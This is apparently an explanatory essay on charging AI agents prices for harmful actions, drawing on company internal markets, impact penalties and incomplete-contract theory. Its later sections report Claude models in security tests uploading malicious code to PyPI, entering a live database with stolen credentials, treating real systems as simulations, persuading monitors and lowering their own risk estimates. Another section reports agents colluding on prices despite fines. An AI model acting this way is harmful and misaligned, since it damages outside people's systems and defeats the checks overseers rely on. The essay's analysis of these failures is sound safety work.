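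The penalty on risk therefore added nothing to safety in these tests, because the gate already blocked the risky actions, but it did affect how many tasks the agent finished. At λ = 0.5 the agent completed 89%, since the planner kept choosing risky shortcuts that the gate then blocked. At λ = 1 and above, the planner took the longer authorised routes and the agent completed every task. Chen's gate has no equivalent penalty, so an agent behind it may keep proposing actions that exceed its budget when a lower-priced route is available.

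Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, gave the same results as the simulated agent, with 25% of attacks succeeding without the gate and none with it. The results match because the test was designed with an unauthorised shortcut in exactly 20 of its 80 tempting tasks. When a malicious message was allowed to forge the authorisation, 25% of attacks succeeded even with the gate. The method also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool after proper authorisation, such as by sending the wrong attachment to a confirmed recipient.

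### Priced actions and impact penalties compared

Priced actions and impact penalties both compare what an agent does with a less disruptive alternative. The main difference is that a price requires an estimate of each harm, while an impact penalty such as attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't. An operator could price familiar actions and use an impact measure to flag unfamiliar ones.

| | Priced actions | Impact penalties |
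|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The estimated loss or danger from an action, often with extra weight on large losses | How far the world departs from a baseline, or how much the agent's abilities change |
| Who supplies the values | The operator, insurer or researcher who assigns losses and risk levels | Nobody has to value each harm, but the designer chooses the measure and its weight λ |
| Baseline | In Chen's scheme, a safe default for each class of action, such as saving a draft | The starting state, doing nothing from the beginning, or doing nothing for one step |
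| When it acts | At a gate before the action runs, or during planning | Usually through the agent's score, in training or when it chooses an action |
| What it needs to know | What the call will do, how likely each loss is and how large it would be | Which states or goals the agent could still reach, both after the action and under the baseline |

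## What companies learned from internal markets

Companies were charging their own divisions for resources long before anyone charged an AI agent for a tool call, and some have reported the results. A transfer price is what one division of a company charges another for goods or services. The money stays within the company, but it counts towards each division's profit, which mostly determines its manager's pay. *Internal Pricing* (Baldenius, 2009) gives the usual reason for charging. The division that sells the final product records the revenue, even if other divisions did much of the work. Unless it pays them, they have little incentive to supply good inputs. It also has no reason to use free inputs sparingly, just as an agent scored only on its task has no reason to be careful with its operator's data.

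In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well. He answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do. A firm that makes its divisions trade with each other may therefore bring back the costs it exists to avoid.

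### Why the right transfer price is hard to find

According to Baldenius's summary, Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1956 that divisions make the choice that is best for the whole firm if the transfer price equals marginal cost. If outsiders would also buy the product, that cost includes what the firm gives up by not selling it to them.

Suppose one division makes motors at a cost of £2 each and another builds them into fans. The fan division's only cost is the motors. To sell *q* thousand fans a day, it has to charge 10 − *q* pounds per fan. The table compares Hirshleifer's price with the price the motor division would choose.

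| Price of a motor | Fans sold per day | Price of a fan | Motor division's profit | Fan division's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 4,000 | £6 | £0 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| £6 | 2,000 | £8 | £8,000 | £4,000 | £12,000 |

At £6 the firm loses a quarter of its profit and its customers pay more. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two divisions in a row each add a margin.

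Head office could impose the £2 price if it knew the motor division's marginal cost, but it rarely knows that cost for each product. Baldenius therefore considers Hirshleifer's rule important in theory but of limited practical value. Head office often uses standard costs instead. The supplying division sets or influences these costs and gains by inflating them.

Something similar can happen to an AI agent if several layers of software add a safety margin to the same estimate of harm. Suppose the disk-space agent earns 3 more points by deleting old files than by archiving them, and deletion does 2 units of expected harm. With a price of 1 per unit and a margin of 25%, the charge is 2.5 and the agent still deletes the files. If the estimating program and the gate each add 25%, the charge is 3.125 and the agent archives the files instead, which leaves the company 1 point worse off. Each margin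 is reasonable by itself, and the designers may not know about each other's margins.

Inflated prices also discourage investment. Suppose the fan division could run an advertising campaign that let it charge £2 more per fan at any level of sales. The motor division would respond by raising its price from £6 to £7. Before counting its cost, the campaign would add £6,750 a day to the firm's profit, but only £2,250 of that would go to the fan division. If the campaign cost £3,000 a day, the fan division wouldn't run it. Economists call this a holdup problem.

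If outsiders sell something comparable, the company can use the market price internally, often with a discount. Some of an agent's costs, such as computing time, also have a market price, but a lost customer record usually doesn't. Without an outside market, the company can let the two managers negotiate a price. In Baldenius's models, this often works better than cost-based pricing because the managers know costs and revenues that head office doesn't. However, negotiation takes effort, and the side that invests expects to share the gain with the other.

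*Influence Activities and Strategic Coordination* examined that effort at one Fortune 100 company, comparing its internal trades with its dealings with outside suppliers. Managers responsible for their own unit's profit haggled over price adjustments, and renegotiation cost more inside the company than in comparable outside markets, as one would expect from Coase's argument. But internal suppliers disclosed more about their costs than outside suppliers did, and cost reduction seemed to work better internally. The study presents its results as exploratory.

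Internal charges can also lead a division to act against the company's interests. In 2013, Mina Kimes reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that the American retailer Sears had split itself into more than 30 units with separate accounts. The appliance unit had to pay fees to the unit that owned Kenmore, Sears's own brand. It could make more money from outside brands, so it gave them better places in the shops. Sears had many other troubles, and nobody can say how much of its decline the internal charges caused. But the fees gave the appliance unit a reason to favor outside brands at the company's expense, a distortion like the one the motor division's margin causes in the example.

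Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, doubted that a firm can reproduce a market. An outside supplier owns its goods until somebody pays for them, so it can sell them elsewhere. A division doesn't own what it makes, so its reward depends on a promise that head office may break when keeping it becomes expensive. An internal market therefore needs rules that head office won't interfere with.

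### Cassini's market in mass, power and money

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had unusual success with such rules when it developed Cassini, the spacecraft that explored Saturn. Each of Cassini's 18 scientific instruments had an allocation of money, mass, electrical power and data rate. Most of the instruments used new technology, so nobody knew exactly how much each would need.

On a typical project, a payload manager keeps a reserve and gives some of it to teams that run short. Matson (2011), who was Cassini's project scientist, lists the faults of this arrangement in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation*. The manager doesn't know enough about the instruments to judge who needs help. A team that says early that it has run out gets the reserve, while one that tries to manage with what it has may find nothing left. Teams hide whatever they haven't used in case the manager takes it away.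 Robin Hanson (1999), who managed a market for Cassini's instruments as a doctoral student, also complained in a mailing-list post that handing out reserves at the last minute to the most desperate teams weakens everyone's incentive to manage resources well.

Cassini's managers instead had experts review each team's plans and then gave the whole margin, about 15%, to the teams. Under its contract, each team's instrument would fly if it was on time and within the team's resources. A team that needed more resources had to get them from another team, which was free to refuse. The system reported every offer and trade electronically, and completed trades were final. Three senior managers could veto a trade.

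Trades could involve several teams. Wessen and Porter's *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* describes a chain in which one team gives mass to a second, which gives money to a third, which gives power to the first. Software searched for such chains. Teams had a strong motive to trade away spare mass and power, which would be worthless after launch. They could also lend money they didn't need that year at interest.

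The exchange needed careful design. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, a study prompted by Cassini, addresses the problem that teams, who know their own needs, may misrepresent them to get more. Its laboratory experiments showed that different trading rules lead to different results. Matson also stresses clear rules, because uncertainty about them "kills" the system.

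Wessen and Porter report that Cassini's instrument costs stayed within 1% of the first estimates and that total mass ended 7% below what the teams had proposed. These figures cover the main craft's teams, not all 18 instruments. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* (Kosmann, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2011) puts the cost growth at 0.9% and compares it with a NASA study of eight missions from the 1980s. Kosmann's doctoral thesis, *On System Engineering a Barter-Based Re-Allocation of Space System Key Development Resources*, offers a better comparison, which looks only at instruments. It compares 26 sets of NASA instruments whose managers reallocated resources by expert judgement with the two sets, for Cassini and the Earth-observing satellite Terra, whose teams bartered.

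| Projects | Average cost growth | Average mass growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cassini's instruments | 0.9% | −7% |
| Cassini's and Terra's instruments | −1.55% | not given |
| 26 other sets of NASA instruments | 73.77% | not given |
| Eight NASA missions of the 1980s | 121% | 24% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but only two projects used bartering, and they weren't chosen at random. Managers willing to try a market may also have been better at keeping to a budget. Bookkeeping could explain some of the gap too, because Cassini's teams received their margin at the start, and their 0.9% growth is measured from an allocation that included it. If the other projects measured growth from allocations without a margin, the comparable figure for Cassini would be about 16%, still far below 74%.

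In *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance*, Kosmann (2017) also simulated 300 imaginary sets of instruments with bartering teams and found average cost growth of −3.365%. He reports that the simulation reproduced Cassini's actual cost growth to within 0.15%. That is a useful check on the software, but because Cassini is one of the two real cases, the simulation adds little independent evidence that bartering works.

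Trading may not have been the main cause. Cassini's managers gave up their reserve and promised a flight to every team that kept its contract, and either change could have made the teams more careful without any trading. If Hanson is right about last-minute reserves, an operator could get some of the benefit with a single agent by setting a budget and refusing to add to it, whereas trading would require several agents with different needs.

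### BP's and Shell's emissions permits

Greenhouse gas emissions are closer to harmful side effects than spacecraft mass is, because they mostly harm people outside the company. In 1998, the oil company BP began a trial of emissions trading among 12 of its business units. In the first trade, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, a North Sea oil field bought permits for 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide at $17 a ton. BP extended the scheme to the whole company in 2000, and it covered 112 units by 2001.

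According to Nicholls's *Oil firms learn trading lessons*, BP set a yearly cap on its emissions, lowered it by 2% annually and divided it among its units based on their past emissions, with deeper cuts for some than for others. A unit that emitted less than its share could sell the surplus to one that found cuts expensive. BP aimed to bring emissions 10% below their 1990 level by 2010 and did so by the end of 2001.

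McAdams and Malone, two management researchers at MIT whose own proposal concerned factory capacity, described BP's internal permit market as managers finding the cheapest emissions cuts for themselves without central intervention. The permit prices raise doubts about that description. A permit for one tonne cost $7.60 on average in 2000 and $36 in 2001. Mark Akhurst, BP's climate change manager, told Nicholls that the price jumped because of an expected permit shortage that never happened. Units didn't pay each other real money, because tax authorities might have suspected BP of shifting profits between countries. Emissions targets were only one of several items on the scorecards that helped determine managers' pay. Akhurst thought real price discovery was too much to expect under these conditions.

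Victor and House (2006) based the first independent study, *BP's emissions trading system*, on interviews with managers and traders. They concluded that trading mainly made people aware of cuts that saved money and gave them no strong price incentive. They also found that BP let the market work only until the cost exceeded what the company would tolerate. Economists call a limit that is relaxed at a certain cost a "safety valve". Akhurst still believed that BP would have taken longer to reach its target without trading. Both accounts can be true, since drawing attention to cheap cuts could have helped BP reach its target sooner even if the price was meaningless. A list of prices in an AI agent's instructions might likewise help by identifying dangerous actions, whatever the prices are.

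Shell started a voluntary emissions trading scheme in 2000. About 30 units joined, which produced about 30% of the company's emissions, but many traded as a group, so there were effectively only seven traders. Permits cost between $2 and $4 a tonne. David Hone, Shell's vice president for climate change, pointed out that the scheme attracted only units that could cut emissions cheaply. It also had no penalties, and Hone compared the permits to Monopoly money.

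Halfway through Shell's permit scheme, some units' emissions rose unexpectedly sharply, and those units successfully argued for extra permits. This unsettled the market because everyone saw that asking the centre for more might work. This kind of trouble follows from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's argument, and Cassini's managers avoided it by keeping no reserve to hand out. An AI agent's operator will likewise be tempted to raise the agent's budget whenever it runs out and holds up urgent work. If the operator always agrees, the budget will do little to limit harm, just as the self-refilling token wallet did little to limit spending.

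Both companies also found that their planning periods were too short. Once BP's units had made the easy cuts, they needed to know their allocations several years ahead before investing in larger cuts. Many of Shell's plants shut down for major work only once every three years. An agent with a separate budget for each job has a similar problem with precautions whose benefits come later. Setting up automatic backups might lower the expected harm of a hundred later deletions, but the agent has no reason to do it if the task value lost to the extra work counts against the current job.

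### Yale's carbon charge

Yale University used a fixed price instead of permits. It tested several designs on 20 buildings, at $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, before extending the charge across the campus. Gillingham, Carattini and Esty (2017) reported in *Nature* that buildings facing a charge used less energy than those without one.

The full programme started in 2017. Yale measures the energy each building uses, calculates the resulting carbon dioxide emissions and charges the unit responsible for the building. At first, it returned the money to the units, with the largest refunds going to buildings that had reduced their energy use. According to the Yale Daily News article *Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives*, energy use on campus fell, but not by enough for a statistical test to attribute the fall to the charge. Yale has since stopped the refunds and put the money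 into large projects to cut emissions.

The charge may have had some effect even though none was clear. Yale was charging $20 a ton at the time of that report and planned to raise the price to $50 over three years, which might have had a visible effect. But Casey Pickett, who directed the programme, said the more basic problem was that the people in charge of a building have limited control over its emissions. They can save some heat, but switching to a cleaner fuel usually requires a major investment by the university.

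A charge similarly can't do much when an AI agent has no safer way to finish its job, but Yale's response suggests that prices could still be useful. The operator could use a record of charges to see which expensive actions the agent keeps needing, and therefore where a better tool would help most. If deletions used up most of the budget, the operator could build a recycle bin.

Even energy use was hard to measure. Yale left out 227 of its 500 buildings for this reason, although the 273 it included produced 75% of the emissions from buildings. Even so, more than 500 firms take a cost of carbon into account when they make investments, according to the *Nature* article cited by Yale Daily News, though doing so is easier than charging every department for what it emits.

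### A market in factory capacity

Trading can in theory guide much more detailed decisions, such as what a factory should make next month. McAdams and Malone (2005), in *Internal Markets for Supply Chain Capacity Allocation*, developed the idea from a scenario for the chip maker Intel. Plant managers would sell rights to receive particular products on particular dates, and salespeople would buy these rights to supply customers. If a customer postponed an order from January to March, the salesperson would sell January rights and buy March ones, lowering the January price and raising the March price. Factories would then make whatever they had sold. McAdams and Malone analysed a mathematical model and did not run the market.

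They proved that such a market maximises the firm's profit under seven assumptions. The assumptions include that there are no fixed costs, that employees care only about their pay, and that the firm can see each factory's total cost and each salesperson's total revenue afterwards. One factory's output must also not affect another's costs, and traders must make every trade that would benefit both sides. The firm doesn't have to know anybody's marginal cost, which removes the main obstacle to Hirshleifer's rule.

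Real firms break several of these assumptions, but McAdams and Malone point out that a firm has remedies that an ordinary market lacks, because it decides how to pay the traders. If one factory is large enough to push prices up, the firm can pay its manager according to the whole firm's profit:

*W* = *Y* + β × (sum of all participants' profits)

where *W* is the wage, *Y* is a fixed amount and β is the manager's share. In the fan example, a motor manager paid this way would choose a price of £2, because the firm then earns £16,000 instead of £12,000. A drawback of sharing profits in general is that managers gain less from running their own divisions well.

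An operator with several AI agents has a similar choice. An agent scored only on its own job behaves like a separate division and ignores the problems it causes for the others. Scoring all the agents on their joint result fixes that, but makes it harder to identify during training which of them did well.

McAdams and Malone propose an internal sales tax for when one shop's sales reduce those of another shop in the same company. Suppose each sale earns the first shop £10 but costs the other £4 in lost business. A tax of £4 per sale makes the first shop take that loss into account. This is a Pigouvian tax, and it is easier to set than a tax on most side effects because the company has both shops' accounts.

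The model also shows why mistakes in this kind of market do little damage. A manager called Frank can make an item for $100 while the market price is $90. Frank means to offer one for $110 but types $11 by mistake, and it sells immediately. If Frank now had to make the item, the firm would spend $100 on something worth $90. But Frank can buy the right back for $90. Frank loses $79, but the firm loses nothing because the factory hasn't made anything yet. When an AI agent deletes the wrong table, the damage is immediate unless a gate holds the deletion back.

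### Which conditions hold for an AI agent

Cassini's market had three advantages: anyone could measure the resources, the managers had fixed the total, and each team knew what it would lose by giving something up. The table compares these conditions with those in the carbon schemes and for an AI agent.

| What has a price | Can people measure it? | Is the total fixed? | Do the people who bear the cost agree to each trade? |
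|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini's mass, power, data rate and money | Yes | Yes | Yes, the teams do |
| BP's emissions | Mostly | Only up to a tolerable cost | No |
| Yale's emissions | In 273 of 500 buildings | No | No |
| An agent's computation | Yes | If the operator doesn't refill the budget | The operator does in advance, by setting the budget |
| An agent's expected harm | No, someone must estimate it | If the operator doesn't raise the budget | Usually not |

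The Cassini model fits an agent's use of computation well. A company with many agents could give each one a budget and let those with easy jobs pass what they don't need to others. It could do the same with other resources that software can count, such as calls to a busy database. Cassini's success is therefore decent evidence for pricing an agent's use of resources, but much weaker evidence for pricing harm.

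In *A proposal for including technical failure risk in market-based resource reallocation*, Guikema (2007) suggested that spacecraft teams trade the risk of technical failure alongside the other resources. A team could then presumably accept a less reliable part in exchange for extra mass, if another team made its own instrument more reliable. This is close to a shared budget for expected harm, but it would need a way to judge how likely each instrument is to fail, which Cassini's market didn't need. Engineers can weigh an instrument before launch to check whether its team kept to the mass limit, but they can't tell that a team kept to its risk limit just because its instrument worked, since a risky instrument can also work by luck.

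Experience can improve such estimates if the outcomes are known soon enough. McAdams and Malone mention that employees at Hewlett-Packard traded shares in predictions of printer sales, with each share worth $1 if the prediction came true and nothing otherwise. The market's forecasts were often more accurate than the marketing department's. Printer sales for December are known in January, so poor forecasters lose money quickly. The harm from a deleted record may be discovered years later or never, so an estimator that set the price too low could go uncorrected for just as long.

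The harms from separate actions also can't always be added together. A kilogram saved on one instrument makes room for a kilogram on another, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whichever oil field releases it. But when losses compound, as with deleted backups, a trade between agents can increase the actual harm even if the total of their separate estimates stays the same.

The last column of the table may matter most. Wessen and Porter think the main benefit of markets is that they move decisions to the people who have the information. A Cassini team that gave up 2 kilograms knew what its instrument would lose, and it could refuse the trade. When a gate charges an agent for dropping a database table, nobody consults or compensates the colleagues who need the records, even though they may be the only people who know that the table matters.

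An operator could come closer to Cassini's arrangement by pricing disk space instead of harm. Software can measure space exactly, and a server has a fixed amount of it. If each team paid for the space its data took up, the team that owned an old table would have to decide whether it was worth keeping, and the agent would delete only what the owners had released. A team could still do damage, because it would save money by deleting a table that another department relied on.

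## Harms that the price leaves out

A price on expected harm can also omit the harm to the department that relied on the table, if the program that estimates harm has no information about that department. An incomplete price list can be worse than none, because it gives the agent a reason to choose actions that cause unlisted harms over actions that cause listed ones.

At λ = 1, deleting old files scores 7, so the disk-space agent drops the table whenever the estimated harm of doing so is below 3. The true harm is 20. If the estimator has no record of the program that reads the table every month, its estimate may be zero, and raising λ then doesn't help. Dropping the table beats the next-best option by 1 point at λ = 0, 3 at λ = 1 and 4 at λ = 2, because the penalty lowers the score for deleting files but not for dropping the table.

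That agent would have dropped the table even without prices, but an incomplete price list can also make an agent do more harm. Suppose the table is smaller, though just as important, and dropping it has a task value of 8. Without prices, the agent deletes the old files for 9 points and does 2 units of harm. At λ = 1, with the table missing from the price list, deleting the files scores 7 and dropping the table still scores 8, so the agent drops the table and does 20 units of harm.

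### How far an omission can go

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how bad an omission can become. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a robot's score depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest value the resources allow.

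If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

Whether that is a disaster depends on two further conditions. First, for any given level of welfare, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad, and diminishing returns on every attribute are usually enough. Second, it must be possible for an omitted attribute to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually takes the person below any given level of welfare. Among all the possible states at or above that level, one has the highest score. The robot can beat that score by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute, so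 it must end up below the level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem using a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers score the system on the first two, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values.

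| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An operator who stopped watching midway would conclude that the score was a good one. (The loss stops at zero here because, with squares, negative values use up resources too. The theorem's unlimited losses need an attribute whose decline keeps freeing resources.)

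The theorem is more worrying for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as raising sales, than for one that frees disk space and stops. It also applies to attributes that are missing from the score, whereas an agent that is penalized too little for each deleted record still has some reason to limit deletions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score would be a real gain. This reasoning supports the idea behind impact penalties, but they expect the remedy to be hard to carry out because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

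The other remedy is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals. This doesn't help in the worst case, where a robot destroys a great deal for a tiny gain and has to be switched off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing, and the score covers the attributes that currently give the person the most value for the resources they use, small improvements in the score are real improvements until the person's priorities change and the score needs revising. An operator could similarly review a price list every week and add whatever had become scarce. This would catch a gradual decline in the diversity of recommendations, but an agent can delete a database table between reviews.

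### The terms nobody writes down

Employers have a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an agent's reward function to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, courts couldn't verify some of the terms, or they plan to renegotiate later. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard these gaps as normal and mostly unavoidable.

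Human workers fill many of these gaps themselves. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such implied terms. Language models have presumably learned many of them from human writing, but a price list adds only the terms that somebody wrote down.

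Economists have also found that it can be a mistake to reward the measurable part of a job too strongly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. The operator of the disk-space agent could similarly give no credit for freeing more than 6 points' worth of space. At λ = 1, archiving then scores 6, deleting old files scores 4, and dropping the table scores 6 minus its estimated harm, so any estimate above zero prevents the drop. The drawback is that the agent always archives, for a net worth of 6, when deleting old files would have achieved 7. If the estimate is exactly zero, archiving and dropping the table are tied, so the operator still needs another safeguard.

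### Four kinds of missing harm

A gate usually counts losses only in the systems that the operator has connected to it. Suppose the disk-space agent fills another department's storage with archived files, so that department's nightly backup fails. The gate prices the archiving at zero because nothing on the agent's own server is lost. The operator could connect the other department's storage, but couldn't connect every computer that the agent might reach over the internet.

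Some harms arise only from a combination of actions. Suppose two agents each delete one of two backups, and losing both does 200 units of harm. Considered separately, each deletion is harmless and therefore free. If both are within the same accounting boundary and the gate prices them in order, the first is still free but the second costs 200. Charging the full amount to whichever agent asks later is arbitrary, but it does protect the data. It works only if one gate covers both agents, which is unlikely if they belong to different companies. Checking every combination in advance is also impractical, because even 20 proposed actions can be combined in more than a million ways. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels, which rate each tool separately, don't account for tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, an agent might have one tool that can read salary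 records and another that can post to a public web page.

Price-fixing is a harm that several agents cause together. A shop that raises its prices alone loses customers to its competitors, but if every shop raises them, customers have to pay more. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a simulated market in which two or three language-model agents set prices for competing products. The same model, instructed to act as a warden, fined them for colluding. The fines generally had little effect, and with some instructions they didn't reduce collusion at all. They also made the market less efficient, and profits stayed above the competitive level. The fines were typically a few per cent of profits, so they may have been too small.

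Other harms fall on people who have no say in the price. Faivre and Cen (2026) describe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* how data centres can raise costs for nearby residents. The utility AEP Ohio told household customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. An operator can pay an agent's entire cloud bill without compensating any of these households. Faivre and Cen also think that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to taxation. One reason might be that an operator could pay the price and cause the harm without the consent of the person affected.

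Finally, a harm can be too large for anyone to repair. Suppose a company owns £1 million and its agent proposes an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing £100 million of damage. The expected harm is £100,000, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only £1,000. A price based on that loss would be a hundredth of the correct one. Even the correct price might not stop an agent with a large enough budget, and an internal charge of £100,000 wouldn't pay for £100 million of damage.

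### When Claude models took real systems for simulations

A price can also be wrong because the estimator has misjudged the setting. Deleting a database in a simulation harms nobody, so an agent that mistakes a real database for a simulated one will price the deletion at zero. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a mistake of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

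The report covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a target computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The tests attached no prices to the models' actions and ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

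In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by uploading a package of harmful code to PyPI, a public library where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One, which belonged to a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could apparently recognise the evidence, but not while it was pursuing its plan.

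Suppose a gate prices an upload by its expected harm, and a real upload does 1,000 units of harm while a simulated one does none. The price is then 1,000 times the probability that the target is real. When Anthropic replayed part of the incident and asked for this probability, Mythos 5 put it at 5%. Asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. The price would have fallen from 50 to between 10 and 20, or less, without any new evidence. A gate should therefore not rely on the acting agent for this probability. A separate copy that sees only the evidence would probably give a higher one. Showing that copy the agent's reasoning could lower its estimate too, since Anthropic found that some of its own monitors would have missed the incident because the model's arguments persuaded them.

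Knowing about the risk wasn't enough to stop the model either. Just before the model committed to the upload, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in around 45% of replays, about as often as before. Telling the model explicitly that the connection led to a live host on the public internet did stop it from uploading by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A correct estimate of harm protects people only if it affects the agent's score or a gate acts on it.

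Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### Does a price give permission?

Critics of pricing also argue that it allows things that a ban would forbid. The best-known evidence is Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) *A Fine is a Price*, which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if they were late. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table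 gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and didn't fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may have feared some unspecified consequence, such as losing their child's place, until they took the fine to mean that nothing worse would happen. Or the fine may have led them to see the teacher's patience as a service they could buy rather than a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that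 a large enough one would reduce lateness.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. According to a 2005 article on Econlib, Rubinstein found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records, and wasn't allowed to speak to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with records for each family, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before the fine. However, fines reduced lateness in surveys that asked people to imagine a similar situation, though people may not act as they say they would.

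When the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine, it had the opposite effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the threat of exclusion fits the first explanation from Haifa well, because parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen.

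An agent that only maximises its score shouldn't react as the Haifa parents did, because subtracting a charge from an option's score can't make that option more attractive unless the operator lifts a ban at the same time. Language models are harder to predict. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) discusses the day-care study alongside theories that people obey rules because of penalties, legitimate authority or social norms, and notes that earlier research hadn't systematically tested whether any of these theories describes language models.

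One of Anthropic's incidents suggests that the effect is possible. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A model that treats access as permission might treat a price the same way, since an instruction that "dropping a table costs 20 points" implies that the agent may drop tables. An operator could test this by giving an agent the same tasks with a ban, with a small price and with neither.

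The operator is probably more like the parents. A person who used to check every deletion may stop once the agent has a budget for deletions. If an insurer or regulator sets a low charge, the operator may also conclude that nothing worse than the charge will follow. One possible remedy, based on the French example, is to make the charge grow with the harm and keep the option of withdrawing the agent's access.

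### What can cover the gap

Impact penalties can catch harmful changes that nobody thought to price. Suppose the disk-space agent loses an extra 5 points for any action it can't undo. Even if the estimated harm of dropping the table is zero, dropping it now scores 5 and archiving scores 6, so the agent archives. But deleting old files now scores only 2, so the agent also archives when the estimator is right about the table, and the operator gets a net worth of 6 per job instead of 7. Since dropping the table has a true net worth of −10, the penalty is worthwhile if the estimator misses that harm in more than about one job in 17. The penalty doesn't help with harms that leave the measured state unchanged. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client, every file on the server is still there. Attainable utility preservation would miss this harm too, unless one of its goals depended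 on secrecy.

A charge for uncertainty covers harms whose estimates are known to be uncertain. The simplest version charges the highest of several estimates, as Chen's premium for irreversible actions does. This also discourages harmless actions that are unfamiliar. Suppose a new compression tool has a task value of 9 and does no harm, but one of five estimators puts its harm at 4 and the others put it at zero. With the average estimate, the tool scores 8.2, and the agent uses it. With the highest estimate, it scores 5, so the agent deletes old files instead, which does 2 units of harm.

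The same approach could help when a real system is mistaken for a simulated one, if the gate treated every system as real until a person confirmed that it was simulated. The gate would then have charged the full 1,000 for Mythos 5's upload. Security testers would have to confirm each simulated target in advance, or their tests would stall. Giving the agent a way to stop can interfere much less with useful work. In another of the four incidents, the test environment shut down a research model's target, and the model went on to break into unrelated systems. Anthropic replayed this incident with an added command that let the model end an impossible task without a penalty. The model used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. No useful work was lost, because none was left to do.

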